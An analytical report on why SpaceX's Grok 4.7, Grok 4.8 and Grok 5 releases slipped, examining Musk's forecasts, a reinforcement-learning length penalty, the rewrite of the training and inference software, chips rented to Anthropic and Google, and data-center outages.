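Of the three, only Grok 4.7 clearly fits the plan. Grok 4.5 was already in beta when Musk spoke, and SpaceX attributed Grok 4.6's gains to work after initial pretraining, so Grok 4.6 probably shared Grok 4.5's base model. SpaceX was therefore releasing a new version about once a month, even in the summer, but pretraining new models less often.

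Musk's more specific dates have a mixed record.

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | Not released |
| Early July 2026 | Grok 4.5 on 9 July | Released on 8 July |
| 4 August | Grok 4.6 "probably next week" | Released on 12 August |
| 4 August | Grok 4.7 in three or four weeks | Released on 21 September, after almost seven weeks |
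| 4 August | Grok 5 before the end of 2026 | Not released by 6 December |
| 14 September | Grok 4.8 to start reinforcement learning that week | Musk confirmed on 10 November that it had started |
| 10 November | Grok 5 in perhaps two or three months | Still open |

The date for Grok 4.5 comes from PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), and the dates Musk gave on 4 August come from an earnings call transcript published by SpaceX (2026). Musk was accurate about Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, both of which he expected within about a week, but less accurate when SpaceX still had substantial training to do. On 4 August he said Grok 4.7 was three to four weeks away, and he repeated that estimate on 12 August, when SpaceX released Grok 4.6.

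He later named 12 September for Grok 4.7, then said it would need a few more days. One possible reason, according to IT之家, is that SpaceX had penalized long responses too heavily during reinforcement learning, so the model stopped too early on hard tasks and did not check its work carefully.

A simple version of such a penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and each token costs *λ* points. If the model has a probability *p* of solving a task after writing *L* tokens, its expected reward for trying is

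*p* − *λL*.

Giving up at once earns about zero, so training encourages the model to try only when its chance of success, *p*, is greater than the expected token penalty, *λL*. With a penalty of 0.01 points per thousand tokens, an easy task solved 90% of the time in 10,000 tokens has an expected reward of 0.8. A hard task solved 30% of the time in 50,000 tokens has an expected reward of −0.2, so the model learns to give up on it. The penalty also discourages the model from checking its answers, because checking uses tokens.

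SpaceX seems to have relaxed the penalty before release. Grok 4.7 wrote about twice as many tokens as Grok 4.6 on the same work, and SpaceX advertised it as better at checking its own answers. Developers may not notice this kind of mistake until a training run is far along, and a company that plans to release a model every month has little time to correct it.

Safety reviews don't appear to have delayed any of these models. Musk gave engineering reasons for the delays to Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment test results. SpaceX replaced Grok 4.7's safeguards, as Deutscher reported at the time, and testing the new ones must have taken some work. But neither SpaceX nor Musk gave that as a reason for the delay.

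### Grok 5

Musk described Grok 5 at an investment conference on 14 November 2025. 新智元 reports that the model would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the models behind Grok 3 and Grok 4. It would handle text, images, video and audio, follow live video and make its own software tools. Musk expected it to be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, by a wide margin, and gave it about a 10% chance of being artificial general intelligence.

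On 8 April 2026, after the first-quarter target had passed, Musk said that SpaceX was training seven models at once in its Colossus II data center. One had 6 trillion parameters and another had 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5, and SpaceX has not announced a final size.

On the August earnings call, Musk said that Grok 5 would train on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years. He thought this would make Grok "by far the best engineer". A rocket company's records could be very useful for this because they may show which designs failed in testing and how engineers fixed them, which is hard to find on the public internet.

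The data could also be slow to prepare. A language model can't learn much from raw sensor readings or drawings in old file formats until someone converts them into a usable form and adds context. US export rules also restrict sharing rocket designs with foreigners, so SpaceX would have to keep Grok from revealing them to customers. Musk did not blame either problem for the delay.

On 10 November he gave his latest estimate, that Grok 5 would be released in two or three months. That would be more than nine months after the end of the first quarter of 2026, which was the target in late 2025. The release was then expected within four or five months, so a year of work had brought it only a few months closer.

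Most of that delay occurred before August. Musk's November estimate is only ten days to six weeks later than the end-of-2026 deadline he gave on the earnings call. His forecasts for Grok 5 may therefore have become more realistic, although he said "maybe" in November and SpaceX had not yet released even Grok 4.8.

### The software rewrite

On 10 November Musk said SpaceX had replaced two programs, JAX and SGLang, with its own systems written in C and C++. He said the rewrite was one reason Grok 4.8 had taken longer, according to EconoTimes.

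JAX is a Python library developed at Google for large numerical calculations. An engineer describes a model's arithmetic in Python, and JAX works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's errors. The training program needs this information to adjust the parameters. JAX also turns the calculation into instructions that can run on thousands of chips at once.

SGLang is an open-source program for inference, which means running a model to produce answers. It groups requests to keep the chips busy. When several requests begin with the same text, it can process that text once and reuse the result.

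Reinforcement learning needs both kinds of software, because the inference program generates the model's attempts and the training program adjusts the model's parameters based on their scores. The company then copies the new parameters to the inference program for the next round. If the two programs round numbers differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and the training program may adjust the parameters incorrectly. A company that writes both programs can design them to round numbers the same way.

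SpaceX also needed JAX's flexibility less than most companies do. JAX runs on chips from several manufacturers, but Musk told investors in August that SpaceX had decided to build exclusively on Nvidia hardware. SpaceX's engineers could therefore write their own software for those chips, without the features they didn't need. But they must now adapt it themselves whenever Nvidia changes its designs, and they will have to do so soon, because SpaceX plans to install mostly Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems in 2027.

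In early December, Musk said that the rewrite had taken about six to eight months and covered pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, according to 新智元. Engineers who had written software for Starlink and Starship helped. They were probably used to C++ and to systems where a failure is very expensive, but many were probably new to training large language models.

The work could plausibly take that long. A mistake in training software may only make the model learn slightly less well, instead of causing a crash as mistakes in ordinary software often do, so engineers have to compare the results with those of the old software, first on small models and then on large ones. The new programs must also be as fast as libraries that specialists have improved for years, and must recover when some of the many thousands of chips fail.

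The rewrite took at least six months, so it must have started by early June even if SpaceX finished it only in December. It was therefore already under way when Musk promised monthly models on 28 June and when he said in August that Grok 5 would arrive by the end of the year. The rewrite can explain why SpaceX was slow, but it did not surprise Musk. It also probably began too late to be the main reason SpaceX missed the first-quarter date for Grok 5.

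The rewrite of the reinforcement learning software fits the delay to Grok 4.8 better. If SpaceX finished pretraining the model on schedule in September, it may have waited up to eight weeks for the new software. Musk hasn't said so, and no independent account of the work has appeared.

SpaceX also extensively revised its examples for supervised fine-tuning. New examples can mean repeating the fine-tuning and checking the result before reinforcement learning begins. Musk did not say how long this took.

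### Could the rewrite speed up later models?

Musk expects later models to benefit gradually. How much time they save depends on which parts of the process become faster. If generating attempts takes up a fraction *f* of a reinforcement learning run, and new software generates them *s* times as fast, the run takes

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

of its former time. Suppose that generation takes up 80% of a 30-day run and becomes 1.5 times as fast. The run then takes 73% of its former time, or about 22 days, which saves eight days. If the rewrite delayed Grok 4.8 by two months, SpaceX would need seven or eight such runs to recover the lost time.

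SpaceX has published no measurements, so these figures only illustrate the scale. Faster inference would also reduce the cost of answering customers. Engineers who control all the software can try ideas that an outside library would make difficult. A company that expects to train models for many years could reasonably accept a delay of a few months for these benefits, but they would come too late to make much difference to a forecast that expires on 24 December.

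### Was computing power the constraint?

SpaceX measures its computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. At the end of June 2026 it had 1.4 gigawatts of "nameplate" capacity, up from 1 gigawatt in March and 0.4 gigawatts a year earlier. This is what the equipment is rated for, and the chips may do less useful work than it suggests if some are idle or not yet connected.

Musk has since raised his targets. In August he expected to have more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027. On the 20 October earnings call, he expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and another 10 in 2027, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). He said SpaceX was on course to add about 200,000 GB300 chips a month for the rest of the year. SpaceX expected capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, about twice the third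 quarter's $19.6 billion.

Not all of this capacity was available to Grok, because SpaceX also rents some of it to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes the same infrastructure as supporting both training and inference for Grok, so chips that answer users' questions can't train a new model at the same time.

The best-known agreement covers Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents for about $1.25 billion a month. In June, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had found the Memphis data center hard to use for Grok. Constantin (2026) explains in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had tried to link it to two other campuses more than ten miles away, but delays in sending data between them caused trouble. Colossus 1 also had an aging network and a mix of Nvidia chip generations, and when chips share a training calculation, the faster ones often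 have to wait for the slower ones. Anthropic could use the site separately from the other campuses, so the capacity was worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX for Grok.

For that reason, the deal would do Grok little harm if it covered only Colossus 1, but SpaceX was also renting out some of the newer capacity that it used to train Grok. It told investors in August that its cloud agreements provided capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II. 新智元, citing a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that SpaceX was using Colossus II to supply Anthropic while also training Grok 5 there, and that the agreements involved about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

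Anthropic's 325,000 chips appear to have been a large share of the total. Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 670,000 AI chips at the Memphis campus in September. If all of Anthropic's chips were there, Anthropic had nearly half. This comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same sites or dates. Newer chips are also far more powerful than older ones, so Anthropic's share of the computing power could be quite different.

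The remaining 345,000 chips would still have been plenty for a model like Grok 4.8. SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of GB300 chips. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. If SpaceX uses more data in proportion to a model's size, the computation grows with the square of the size. Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, would then need about 2.8 times as much computation as a Grok 4.5 with 1.5 trillion. SpaceX could do that in the same time with 2.8 times as many chips. Nor was the size new to the company, since the figures Musk gave for Grok 5 imply that the model underlying Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters.

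By the same rule, a Grok 5 with 6 trillion parameters would need 16 times as much computation as Grok 4.5, and one with 10 trillion would need 44 times as much. If Grok 4.5 used 50,000 chips and Grok 5 could use all 345,000, pretraining would take more than twice as long as Grok 4.5's for the smaller version of Grok 5 and more than six times as long for the larger one. This calculation assumes that the models use the same proportion of their parameters for each token, which SpaceX has not confirmed, and it leaves no chips for customers or other experiments. Computing power could therefore constrain Grok 5, particularly if SpaceX trains several large models at once, as it did in April.

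TechCrunch (2026) reported that SpaceX's prospectus described plans to expand Grok to "multiple trillions of parameters", but developers can also improve a model without making it larger. 新智元 cites GLM-5.4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that runs some of its layers repeatedly. With 750 billion parameters, it reportedly performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion. If others can repeat that result, SpaceX may have waited a long time for a larger model than it needed.

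### Why SpaceX kept renting out chips

SpaceX's decisions are further evidence that it was not desperate for more chips for Grok. The Anthropic agreement has a 90-day notice period, so SpaceX could have given notice when Grok 4.7 came out and had the capacity back by about 20 December. Instead, it took on more customers. At the August earnings call, SpaceX said it had signed another $6.7 billion of cloud contracts covering six months, with service beginning in October.

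The financial incentive was strong. SpaceX estimated that new computing equipment could pay for itself in less than a year. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, passing revenue from Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. 金融界 attributes the growth to new cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok. The AI business went from an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter to a profit of $431 million.

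If the $1.25 billion a month is the rent for the 325,000 chips, Anthropic pays about $3,850 per chip each month. SpaceX would then lose nearly $1.2 billion in rent by using 100,000 of them to train Grok for three months. Musk could have accepted that loss, but investors might reasonably have preferred the rent, especially while SpaceX was still rewriting the software that Grok needed.

More chips would also have been of limited use without the electricity and cooling to run them. Musk said on the October call that power and cooling constrained AI companies more than the supply of chips did. He had recently spent four days a week in Memphis getting Colossus II running, and SpaceX planned to add 20 gigawatts of power and cooling in 2027 so that neither would delay the use of new chips.

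SpaceX also plans a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin units by the end of June 2027. Musk thought it could help make Grok the best model, or at least a very competitive one. The cluster would arrive too late for a Grok 5 released in January or February. It would also arrive after March, when Musk had predicted SpaceX would take the lead.

### Outages and staff departures

Some of SpaceX's existing capacity was unreliable. The company's first two data centers opened with much less backup equipment than other large cloud providers use, so one fault could stop a whole cluster, according to reporting by The Information that 杨 summarizes in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*. In the sites' early days, power failures stopped researchers' work for hours and erased some training progress.

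Training programs limit such losses by regularly saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a failure, engineers restart from the last checkpoint and repeat only the work done since then. Occasional losses of a few hours can't explain a two-month delay, but frequent ones would add up, and engineers would also need time to find the faults.

In early September, construction work affected a power line and caused an outage in Memphis. The outage took some Grok models offline and also affected Anthropic and Google. Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* that SpaceX apologized to its "compute partners". Grok 4.7 missed its 12 September date shortly after the outage, but the reported cause of that delay was the penalty for long responses.

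In late June, Musk had already replaced Dan Rowland, the head of SpaceX's data centers, with Wesley Salandro, a former vice president of rocket production. Rowland soon left the company, and the data centers' heads of physical infrastructure, security, purchasing and finance left over the following weeks. At least two former team members went to competitors, one to OpenAI and one to Anthropic. More than 300 rocket and Starlink engineers temporarily joined the project to fill the gaps.

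The new managers wanted more backup power and cooling, and fuller testing before a site opened. The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reported that this could slow construction. Musk nevertheless raised his capacity targets the following month, so any slowdown was apparently smaller than expected, at least in his forecasts. The reports connect these departures with data center construction, but none cites the departures as a cause of the delay to Grok 4.8 or Grok 5.
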